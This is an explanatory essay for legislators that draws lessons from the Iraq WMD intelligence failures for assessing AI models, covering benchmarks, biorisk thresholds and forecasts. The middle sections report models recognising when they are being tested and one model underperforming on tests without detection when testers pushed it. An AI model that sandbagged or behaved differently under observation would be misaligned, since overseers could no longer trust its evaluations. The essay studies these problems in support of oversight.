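- That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing things. This is the division chief's recollection, and officials' memories of what followed conflict. He thought the news was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other sources.

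CIA officials argued about Curveball at a meeting on 19 December 2002. An operations officer pointed out that nobody had vetted him, that his stories had improved over time and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master of" the case, and the analyst's view prevailed. Nobody had told Secretary of State Powell about the doubts when he cited the mobile factories in his speech to the Security Council seven weeks later.

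After the war the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the mobile factories had existed. It concluded that two trailers that coalition troops had captured were almost certainly for making hydrogen. In May 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA recalled Curveball's reports as fabricated. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, thought the most damning part of the story was that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning his reliability.

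The estimate described Curveball as a defector the agencies considered "credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought someone had checked him and found him trustworthy. A member of Congress could have discovered the difference by asking whether any American had questioned him.

### The reports that London withdrew

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had five main sources of its own on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Two of them provided about two-thirds of the reports it circulated on these weapons in 2002. After the war SIS re-examined all five sources, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors published the results.

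One of the two dominant sources had been accurate on some subjects, but on weapons he was repeating what he had heard from well-placed friends in Baghdad. The other had relied on a new informant whose reports SIS now seriously doubted. A third source, whom SIS had described as "on trial", had reported in mid-September 2002 that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agent. His report reassured the officials finishing the September dossier. SIS withdrew it in July 2003, and the man who had supposedly provided the information denied doing so. SIS still trusted the remaining two sources, whose reports on Iraq's weapons had been less worrying than the others.

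SIS also received Curveball's reports. For two years the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) noted that nobody had corroborated them. In September 2002 a new informant described mobile equipment for growing single-cell protein, which can be used as animal feed. He was suspicious of its real purpose but did not connect it with biological weapons. The dossier presented his report as corroboration, and Blair told the Commons that intelligence "confirms" that Iraq had mobile weapons facilities.

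When SIS officers finally questioned Curveball after the war, they found that the German reports contained an important technical error, which one interview in 2000 could have revealed. The factories he described would have made a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. So even if everything he said had been true, it would not have shown that Iraq had a stockpile.

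Butler's committee blamed long chains of informants, SIS's practice of asking reliable agents about matters outside their knowledge, and an urgent demand for intelligence that led to untested sources getting more credit than usual. It did not think exiles with an interest in exaggerating were the main problem. The committee also criticised a reorganisation of SIS. Until the mid-1990s, the officers who checked the quality of reports had been independent of those who produced them. To save staff, SIS then put both in the same teams, under leaders responsible for output, and gave more of the checking jobs to junior officers. The head of SIS defended the change but acknowledged that the service had been short of experienced people and under pressure to produce.

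### Purchases with more than one explanation

The agencies knew a good deal about what Iraq was buying and building, but nearly all of it was dual-use. Iraq had built a new castor oil plant, for example. Castor oil has many civilian uses, but the pulp left from pressing the beans can be made into the poison ricin. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the analysts had done well at showing how such things could help a weapons programme. But the analysts had then assumed, usually without direct evidence, that Iraq wanted them for that purpose. Most agencies made the same assumption about the aluminium tubes.

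Iraq often used front companies to buy dual-use goods secretly, but it bought entirely harmless goods the same way, so the secrecy did not show that the goods were meant for weapons. It had seemed conclusive because analysts reasoned that Iraq would have no need to hide legitimate purchases. American analysts who followed the Oil for Food programme, under which the United Nations let Iraq trade oil for civilian supplies, knew several reasons why Iraq hid them. The United Nations often refused goods with a possible weapons use even when Iraq needed them for something else, its procedures were slow, and secret deals made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a share of the money.

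Iraq would therefore be expected to be secretive whether or not it was making weapons, so its secrecy was weak evidence either way. The activities of scientists from the old weapons programmes were weak evidence for the same reason. Analysts were suspicious of anything these scientists did, and hardly considered that Iraq might just be finding work for expensive experts whose programmes had closed.

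### When finding nothing counted as evidence

The analysts had good reason to suspect concealment. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and in 1991 the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much larger than they thought. They did not want to underestimate Saddam Hussein again. The WMD Commission did not blame them for starting from the hypothesis that he still had weapons. It also accepted that only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work and destroy stocks, so even an excellent spy might not have settled the question.

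Analysts believed that Iraq had weapons, and they attributed the lack of evidence to what the estimate called "vigorous" efforts at denial and deception. The intelligence did show that Iraq was hiding some activity, but not what the activity was or why. Their reasoning became circular, because they treated the failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them, and then explained that failure by Iraq's skill at hiding things.

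This affected the collection of new evidence too. The agencies instructed their officers to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether it had any. Analysts assumed that informants who denied that a programme existed were lying or ignorant, but welcomed those who described one. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing at a suspect vaccine institute, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience.

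The clearest example is a CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker, which said that "years of fruitless searches" by the inspectors indicated that the mobile factories were "well hidden". The commission concluded that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by assuming that Iraq had weapons unless someone showed otherwise, and that their theory about the tubes "almost could not be disproved".

The memorandum contains a mistake in logic that is easy to miss. If the factories existed, then years of failed searching would indeed suggest that Iraq had hidden them well. But the failures should also have made it less likely that they existed at all. Suppose that p is the probability, before a search, that the weapons exist, and d is the chance that the search would find them if they did. If the search finds nothing, and cannot produce a false discovery, the new probability is:

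P(weapons exist | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

An analyst might start with a 50% probability that Iraq has the weapons, and expect a search to find them four times out of five if they exist. Finding nothing should then lower the probability to about 17%. If Iraq hides weapons so well that the search would find them only one time in five, the probability falls to about 44%. If the search has no chance of finding them, it stays at 50%. No assumption about Iraq's skill at concealment can raise it above 50%, so a failed search is never evidence that the weapons exist.

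It was hard to say how thorough a search would have to be. Officials told Butler's committee that all the chemical and biological agent that Iraq had not accounted for in 1998 would fit into one petrol tanker. In July 2004 the committee wrote that only "a rash person" would assert that nobody would ever find such stocks. That was a fair warning against certainty, but by then the searches had gone on for more than a year.

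British assessments had a milder form of the same weakness. Butler's committee praised the JIC's work on Iraq's nuclear programme, where it had considered other explanations and admitted earlier mistakes. But on chemical and biological weapons, the JIC had tended towards the worst case and used "a different burden of proof". The Iraq Inquiry quoted that passage in its chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*.

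### AI systems that outsiders cannot test

Officials who assess a foreign, unreleased or future AI model have only indirect evidence to go on, much as the analysts did after 1998.

Chips are the most tangible evidence. They are a good guide to what a developer could attempt, because computing power limits what it can train, but weak evidence of what it has achieved. Officials can estimate a company's computing power from export records and the size of its data centres, but the same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or do other work. Counting the chips that enter a country also misses those its companies rent abroad, as Chinese developers have done. And a company with better methods will produce a better model from the same number of chips.

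Companies also publish test scores and statements about their progress, but they choose which tests to publish and may want to look advanced to investors or harmless to regulators. The information can still be useful, but an assessor should tell readers about the company's interest, as SIS did when it learned that one of its informants had links to Iraqi opposition groups. Five articles repeating one company's announcement should count as one source. The WMD Commission noticed that a steady run of reports in the president's daily briefs gave the impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same person.

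Open-weight models are much easier to assess, because a government can run its own tests without needing the developer's permission or relying on its claims. These tests give direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the developer's capabilities, since the developer may have kept a stronger model to itself, as the leading American companies have done.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. The usual way to arrive at such a figure is to take the score of the best Chinese model on a benchmark and look up when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model matches in October what an American one scored in March, the gap is seven months. A legislator who hears a figure like this should know what it leaves out:

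- The gap depends on the benchmark. A company may be close behind in mathematics and a long way behind in running long software projects, and it can train its model for a well-known test.
- The calculation uses release dates. If one company releases models as soon as they are ready and another holds them back for months, the gap will be wrong by the difference.
- A month is not a fixed amount of progress. At the faster pace that Epoch AI has measured since April 2024, a gap of seven months covers almost twice as much ability as it did before, so a follower can fall further behind while the number of months stays the same.

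None of this shows how long a rival would need to catch up, which is a forecast. In 1997, American nuclear analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and they admitted they could not tell whether the five to seven years had already begun. Anyone who forecasts that a foreign developer is two years from some capability should be just as clear about when the two years begin and what evidence there is that the work is under way.

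### How test results can mislead

Evaluators who can use the model themselves have much better evidence than anyone had about Iraq's weapons, but their results can still overstate or understate what the model can do.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified was for a time a leading test of whether AI could fix bugs in real software. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI said the test was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the test items that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems overstate a model's ability and faulty ones understate it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. One model may also have seen more of the leaked problems than another, so a legislator who compares their scores may learn mainly what was in their training data.

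A test may also fail to show everything a model can do. Evaluators may give the model too little time, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model can do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge that it has because it refuses to answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts refusals as correct answers, which makes the score a cautious upper limit.

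Counting refusals as correct answers is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it can cause confusion. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and refuses five, for a score of 65%. Its successor also answers 60 correctly but refuses 20, so it scores 80%, although it has shown no more knowledge. The LessWrong commentary suggests that this may explain the few large increases in GPT-6 Astra's results on one group of biology tests. The adjusted score is an upper limit, and readers can mistake this worst case for the most likely one, as happened with the JIC's assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators can avoid this by also reporting the score without counting refusals as correct.

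Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and they have an interest in the results. They may want a model to look impressive to customers and safe to regulators. The SIS reorganisation is a useful comparison because it put the officers who checked reports under managers who had to produce them. Butler's witnesses thought the need for output had gradually weakened the checks, though they did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. A company that wants to release a model next month may put the same pressure on its safety testers.

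Outside evaluators are a partial remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model that September, covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Outside evaluators still depend on the developer for access and time, so a legislator should find out what the evaluators asked for and did not get.

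Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI amended it to clarify which behavioural tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a caution that a legislator who had read only the first version would have missed.

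### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported in Fortune that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and told the testers it would prefer them to be honest about it. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the samples it took from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation.

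These figures may understate how often models recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators often look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, for instance in remarks about how someone will grade it, and they miss any awareness that the model does not put into words. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily act differently because of it, just as a driver who knows that an examiner is in the car may drive as usual. Legislators need to know whether the model's behaviour changed, which a rate of awareness does not measure.

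The effect also depends on what the test is for. If evaluators want to know how a model tends to behave, its awareness of being tested is a serious problem, because the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If they want to know what it can do, awareness matters only if the model then holds back. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra gives some reason for concern about this, because it reports that the model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to.

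### Whether "the model may be hiding it" repeats the error

An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability may warn that the model could be hiding it. This resembles the argument about Iraq, and the evidence is similar in one respect. Iraq had concealed weapons programmes before 1995, and testers have shown that a model can conceal an ability, though that model, GPT-6 Astra, underperformed because they pushed it to. Neither fact shows that concealment is happening in the case being judged.

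The statement is correct as a warning about how much a clean result proves. In the earlier calculation, a clean result lowered the probability to 17% without the possibility of concealment, but only to 44% with it. For a similar reason, an evaluator who thinks a model may be concealing capabilities should have less confidence in the test. She would repeat the analysts' mistake if she treated a clean result as evidence of concealment, or if she could think of no result that would change her mind.

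AI evaluators have an advantage over the analysts, because they can repeat a test under different conditions. Several findings would count against concealment:

- Evaluators train the model directly on the task and reward it for doing well, and its scores barely rise. A hidden ability would probably have appeared quickly.
- The model performs and behaves in the same way whether or not it seems to think it is in a test.
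- Records from months of real use agree with the test results. OpenAI has tried to narrow the difference between tests and real use by simulating its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, according to the contents of the GPT-6 Astra System Card.
- Outside evaluators with deeper access to the model look for the ability and do not find it.

None of these is conclusive, and a very capable model might defeat some of them, but each should lower the probability at least a little. Evaluators should write down before the test which results would lower it and by how much. In 2002 nobody in the American agencies had said in advance what Iraq would look like if it had no weapons, so nothing the inspectors reported could be recognised as a sign that it had none.

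A government may still decide to guard against an ability that nobody has found, because a mistake would do serious harm. That can be reasonable, but officials should then describe the decision as a precaution and not tell legislators that the model has the ability.

### Questions for the assessor

A legislator's staff will rarely see the raw evidence, and few of them could evaluate it if they did, but they can still ask about it. The questions below require no technical knowledge, and most of them would have exposed a weakness in the 2002 estimate.

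- Who observed this directly? If the answer is another government or the developer, has anyone on your side questioned the source or run the test?
- If you took away your most important source or test, what could you still say? The State Department analyst had a clear answer to this about Curveball, but the committee's staff only heard it after the war.
- Do your sources know about this independently, or did some of them get it from the others?
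- Has anyone withdrawn, corrected or questioned any of this evidence? Did everyone who had used it hear about that?
- What else could explain the purchase, the chip count or the test score? Would you expect to see the same thing if your conclusion were wrong?
- What did you look for and not find?
- Which result would make you lower your estimate, and did you write it down before you looked?
- For a gap between countries: which benchmark did you use, did you count from release dates, and what do you know about unreleased models?
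- For a test: which version of the model did you use, how long did it have, and with what tools? How did you count refusals? Could the model have seen the questions in training?
- Who designed the test, who ran it and who could have stopped the results from coming out?
- Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and did it behave differently when it did?

An assessor may not be able to answer all of these questions, particularly about a foreign developer. "We don't know" is a useful answer, and staff should make sure it reaches the member who has to vote.

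## Carrying uncertainty from the evidence to the headline

Even when an assessor is candid about a weak source, members of Congress learn of the doubt only if it is kept through several rounds of drafting. In 2002 most of the doubts were lost in that process. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence partly blamed layering, which means building a judgement on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainty forward.

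The committee did not object to building on earlier judgements, which analysts have to do whenever they connect scattered reports. But a new judgement is subject to the uncertainty in the earlier ones as well as its own. Drafters who forget this will sound more certain at each stage even though they have learned almost nothing new.

### From a tanker truck to 500 tonnes

Conclusion 4 of the Senate report traces the claim about Iraq's chemical stockpile to the presence of a specific tanker truck, which analysts thought was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They judged, largely because of the truck, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. They then concluded, largely because of those supposed movements, that Iraq had restarted production and held up to 500 metric tons of agent. Readers of the estimate saw the tonnage but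 had no way of knowing that it depended largely on the truck.

Some invented figures show what happens to the probability along the way. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the truck really was a sign of weapons activity. If it was, there is a 70% chance that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and if it was not, there is still a 20% chance. The same two figures apply to the step from moving weapons to producing them:

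P(moving weapons) = 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.55

P(renewed production and a stockpile) = 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.475

The final claim has a probability of 47.5%, even though each analyst could honestly have called his own step likely. The 20% figures represent the other reasons to believe the claim, such as the old stocks that Iraq had never accounted for. Without those reasons, one false step would rule out everything after it, and the probability would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

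The truck has surprisingly little effect on the final probability, which is 0.30 + 0.25p, where p is the probability that the truck was a sign of weapons activity. Proof that the truck was harmless would lower the final probability from 47.5% to 30%, and proof that it was a sign of weapons activity would raise it only to 55%. If the analysts added more steps of the same kind, the result would approach 40% regardless of what they learned about the truck.

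Nobody recorded what odds the real analysts would have given. They must also have made further assumptions to estimate a tonnage, and a claim about how much agent Iraq had made cannot be more probable than the claim that it had made any.

The committee found the same fault in the claim that every main part of the biological programme was active. The agencies had based that claim primarily on the mobile factories, and therefore on Curveball. David Kay, who had led the Iraq Survey Group, told the committee that the agencies' thinking was like a train that seemed "to always be going in the same direction". Analysts added new evidence that fitted their view and tended to throw aside evidence that did not.

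The estimate contained some caveats, but several made Iraq sound more dangerous. The agencies wrote, for example, that "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts". A reader would conclude that the programmes were probably bigger than described, but the analysts could not tell whether Iraq was hiding its work or had stopped it. The public White Paper had even fewer caveats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

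The committee judged the estimate by a rule usually credited to Colin Powell: analysts should tell policymakers what they know, what they don't know and what they think, and make clear which is which. The analysts thought that Iraq had weapons and stated this as fact, although they did not know whether many of Iraq's dual-use purchases had been completed.

### What "probable" means

Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates process for fifteen years, was already worried about this problem in 1964. His *Words of Estimative Probability*, published that year, begins with an officer briefing others on aerial photographs. The officer states as fact that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. He then says that it is "almost certainly" military, and that it is "possible" its owners will add it to their system of strategic bases. The listener has to notice the shift from a measurement to a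 confident judgement and then to something close to a guess.

Kent had discovered in 1951 how badly readers could misunderstand such words. An estimate that year called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

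He proposed giving a few expressions fixed values. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about six points, "probable" would mean 75%, give or take twelve, and "chances about even" would mean 50%, give or take ten. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and the CIA later acknowledged in its introduction to the essay that his efforts at quantification "did not prevail". Wark surveyed how people in the field understood these terms in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on the rest. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main publications, but the practice did not become standard.

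The Iraq estimate changed this. NIU, the National Intelligence University, lists it among the estimates whose authors used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform act that requires officials to check whether the agencies' papers "properly caveat and express uncertainties". The agencies adopted common analytic standards in 2007, as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has overseen the agencies since 2005. Authors who state a probability in words must choose from one of two sets of terms, which the directive ties to the percentages that *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) reproduces:

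| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

On this scale an analyst would have to call the 47.5% in the truck example a "roughly even chance", and the 34.3% "unlikely", even though every step leading to them was "likely". Kent would have called 85% "probable", but an analyst today would call it "very likely", so nobody should use the new table to interpret an old estimate.

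Probability is different from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She might also put the chance of a secret factory at 50% because she has hardly any evidence, and the next report could change her mind completely. *ICD 203* forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. It also says analysts should explain what makes them uncertain, how far a judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, what developments would make them more or less sure.

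British readers had similar trouble. JIC drafters had no agreed glossary and used "we judge", "we assess" and "we believe" as ordinary English, but Lord Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors heard that some readers thought the phrases were meant differently. The committee wanted the JIC to state serious gaps in the intelligence next to its key judgements and to review its conventions, but it did not recommend any particular scale.

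Some practitioners dislike the American scale. A former insider, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls it "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that analysts seldom use it and waste time debating whether something is likely or very likely. He has a point about quick emails and telephone calls, which is how much of the work gets done. But he also explains that by "quite unlikely" he means less than 30% of the time. That range is not on the scale, so a reader who knew the directive would have misunderstood him without the explanation.

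Some evidence suggests that expressing uncertainty in numbers helps. In 2011 the agencies' research arm began sponsoring a forecasting contest, and people with some training in basic numerical probability won it easily, according to the CIA's review of *War and Chance*, a book on uncertainty in foreign policy. The review also reports good results from a Canadian intelligence unit that experimented with numbers. Dhami (2018) points out that analysts rely on each other's earlier reports, so if one of them misreads a colleague's "likely", the mistake can grow in later reports. A shared scale would have made the chain from the truck to the stockpile easier to check. It might not have changed the main conclusion in 2002, because most analysts believed that Iraq had weapons and could have written "very likely" in good faith.

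### From a biology test to a laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The argument that a particular model can do so often has several steps: the model scores well on a written biology test, so it could help a novice in a real laboratory, so it has crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators can easily measure the first step, and by 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting experiments. The second is much harder to measure, and people had mostly assumed it.

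*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI models improve novices' performance in biology. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no experience of laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

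The participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of participants who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

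Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio between the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

Other results suggested a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference among participants who attended at least 35 sessions met it. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

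After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. An analyst using the American scale could therefore write that AI "very likely" helps novices at least a little, while a headline writer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference. A legislator who heard only one of these statements would misunderstand what the researchers had learned.

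The trial was too small to settle the question, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

The results have other limits. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project, so success in the trial would not have shown that someone could do the whole job alone. The participants were beginners at using AI. Two in five of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. More skilled users might have benefited more,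 and companies have since replaced the mid-2025 models used in the trial with much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

Even so, the trial is good evidence that a written test can overstate how much a model helps in practice. An assessor who concludes from a test score alone that "this model can help novices make a virus" is assuming that a high score translates into practical help, which turned out to be the weakest step in the argument.

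### Anthropic's judgements on novel weapons

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, described in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. The trial of novices is relevant to CB-1 but provides very little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with laboratory experience.

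In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was past CB-1 but short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without protections the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again put the new model between the two thresholds, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic had run fresh tests on Opus 5.5. But the judgement on Opus 5.5 partly depended on the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, and the summary's biology passage does not mention that Anthropic had been uncertain about Mythos 5.1, so someone who read only the later summary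 would think the matter more settled than it was.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

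MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for the earlier decision. Most of it came from exercises in which people, some of them experts, worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a sound sense of its own reliability. MCNAIR wants independent assessors to check such findings. These exercises address the real question more directly than a written test does, but they take time and their results depend on who takes part. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their participants left the laboratory, whereas Anthropic released three new versions of its top models between June and November.

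A single threshold also hides how close a model is to it. "Below CB-2" could describe a model with a 5% chance of being over the line or one with a 40% chance, and a legislator cannot tell which from phrases such as "much less clear". *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, a post on LessWrong, proposes extra levels between the thresholds. Companies would say in advance which partial results would trigger more precautions, making it harder to explain away an awkward result later. The post acknowledges that people would still have to use judgement. Developers could also publish their estimate of the probability that they have misjudged the model. How much protection a 10% or 40% chance deserves would then depend on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

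Separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion strengthen it, so the conclusion can be more certain than any one of them would justify alone. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) It offers four supporting claims, rating such misalignment "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is stronger than any of these claims, which would be a fault if they were layered, as in the Iraq estimate, because a conclusion gets weaker with each step that depends on the one before.

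Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance of a problem, and that each of three tests is twice as likely to give a clean result if there is no problem as if there is one. Three clean results lower the probability of a problem to 11% if the tests are independent. If the same flaw affects all three, so that the second and third add no information, the probability falls only to 33%. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be a flaw of this kind.

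### Reading a forecast

A forecast of AI progress is best read as a set of probabilities spread over many years, though it usually reaches the public as a single date. If a forecaster's median is 2040, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will happen by then and a 50% chance that it will happen later or never. One forecaster with that median might be almost sure that the event will happen between 2038 and 2042, while another might think it could easily happen next year or next century.

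Legislators usually need the probability for a particular date more than they need the median. If a forecaster puts 20% on an event before 2029 and 50% on it by 2040, a legislator who hears only "2040" may decide that the next Congress can deal with it, even though most people would insure against a one-in-five chance within about two years. If 2029 arrives and the event hasn't happened, the forecaster should lower her probability for 2040 to 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%, and her median moves past 2040. This revision is not an admission of error, because the passing of the early dates can justify it without any other new evidence.

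Well-informed people disagreed widely in late 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil said this was much less likely. Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 was the most aggressive of the three.

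| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extremely capable AI | Early 2027 | Above 50% in some statements, unclear in others |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | About 2028 | Expected, with no figure |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | Expected, with no figure |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
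| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% (median) |

The forecasters were predicting different events, so part of the spread may come from different definitions. Full automation, for instance, could come years after AI that outperforms every expert, because companies would still have to build the machines and put them to work. It makes more sense to average the experts' probabilities that an event will happen by a chosen date than to average their predicted dates, since 2028 and 2050 would average to 2039, a year neither expert predicted. If one expert gives a 60% chance by the chosen date and the other gives 10%, the average is 35%.

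Past forecasting errors are a reason to keep the range wide, and some of the clearest are in mathematics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and did not expect a score near 50% until 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

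In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result counts in the experts' favour, because they had thought it almost four times as likely, but it does not prove that a 2.3% forecast was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 cases. The fair test of a forecaster is to collect many of her predictions and check whether the things she called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time.

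Progress in 2026 also outpaced more recent expectations. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the results in mathematics were a major reason he changed his mind.

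Forecasters have also expected too much. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the forecasters had overrated both the novices and the help that AI would give them. A legislator therefore can't correct for past errors by moving every forecast a few years earlier. Computers can often check a piece of mathematics, and a model can practise on it millions of times, but a beginner growing cells has to get everything right by hand. These are only a few cases, but they are a reason to ask whether a forecaster's successes came from the same kind of task as the one in the bill.

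## Finding the expert dissent and weighing it

Forecasters usually disagree in public and under their own names, but experts inside a government or a company tend to argue in private, and a legislator sees only the text they settle on. American specialists argued for almost eighteen months about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The tubes became the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, yet George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators he had not known about the argument until mid-September 2002.

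### Rotors or rockets

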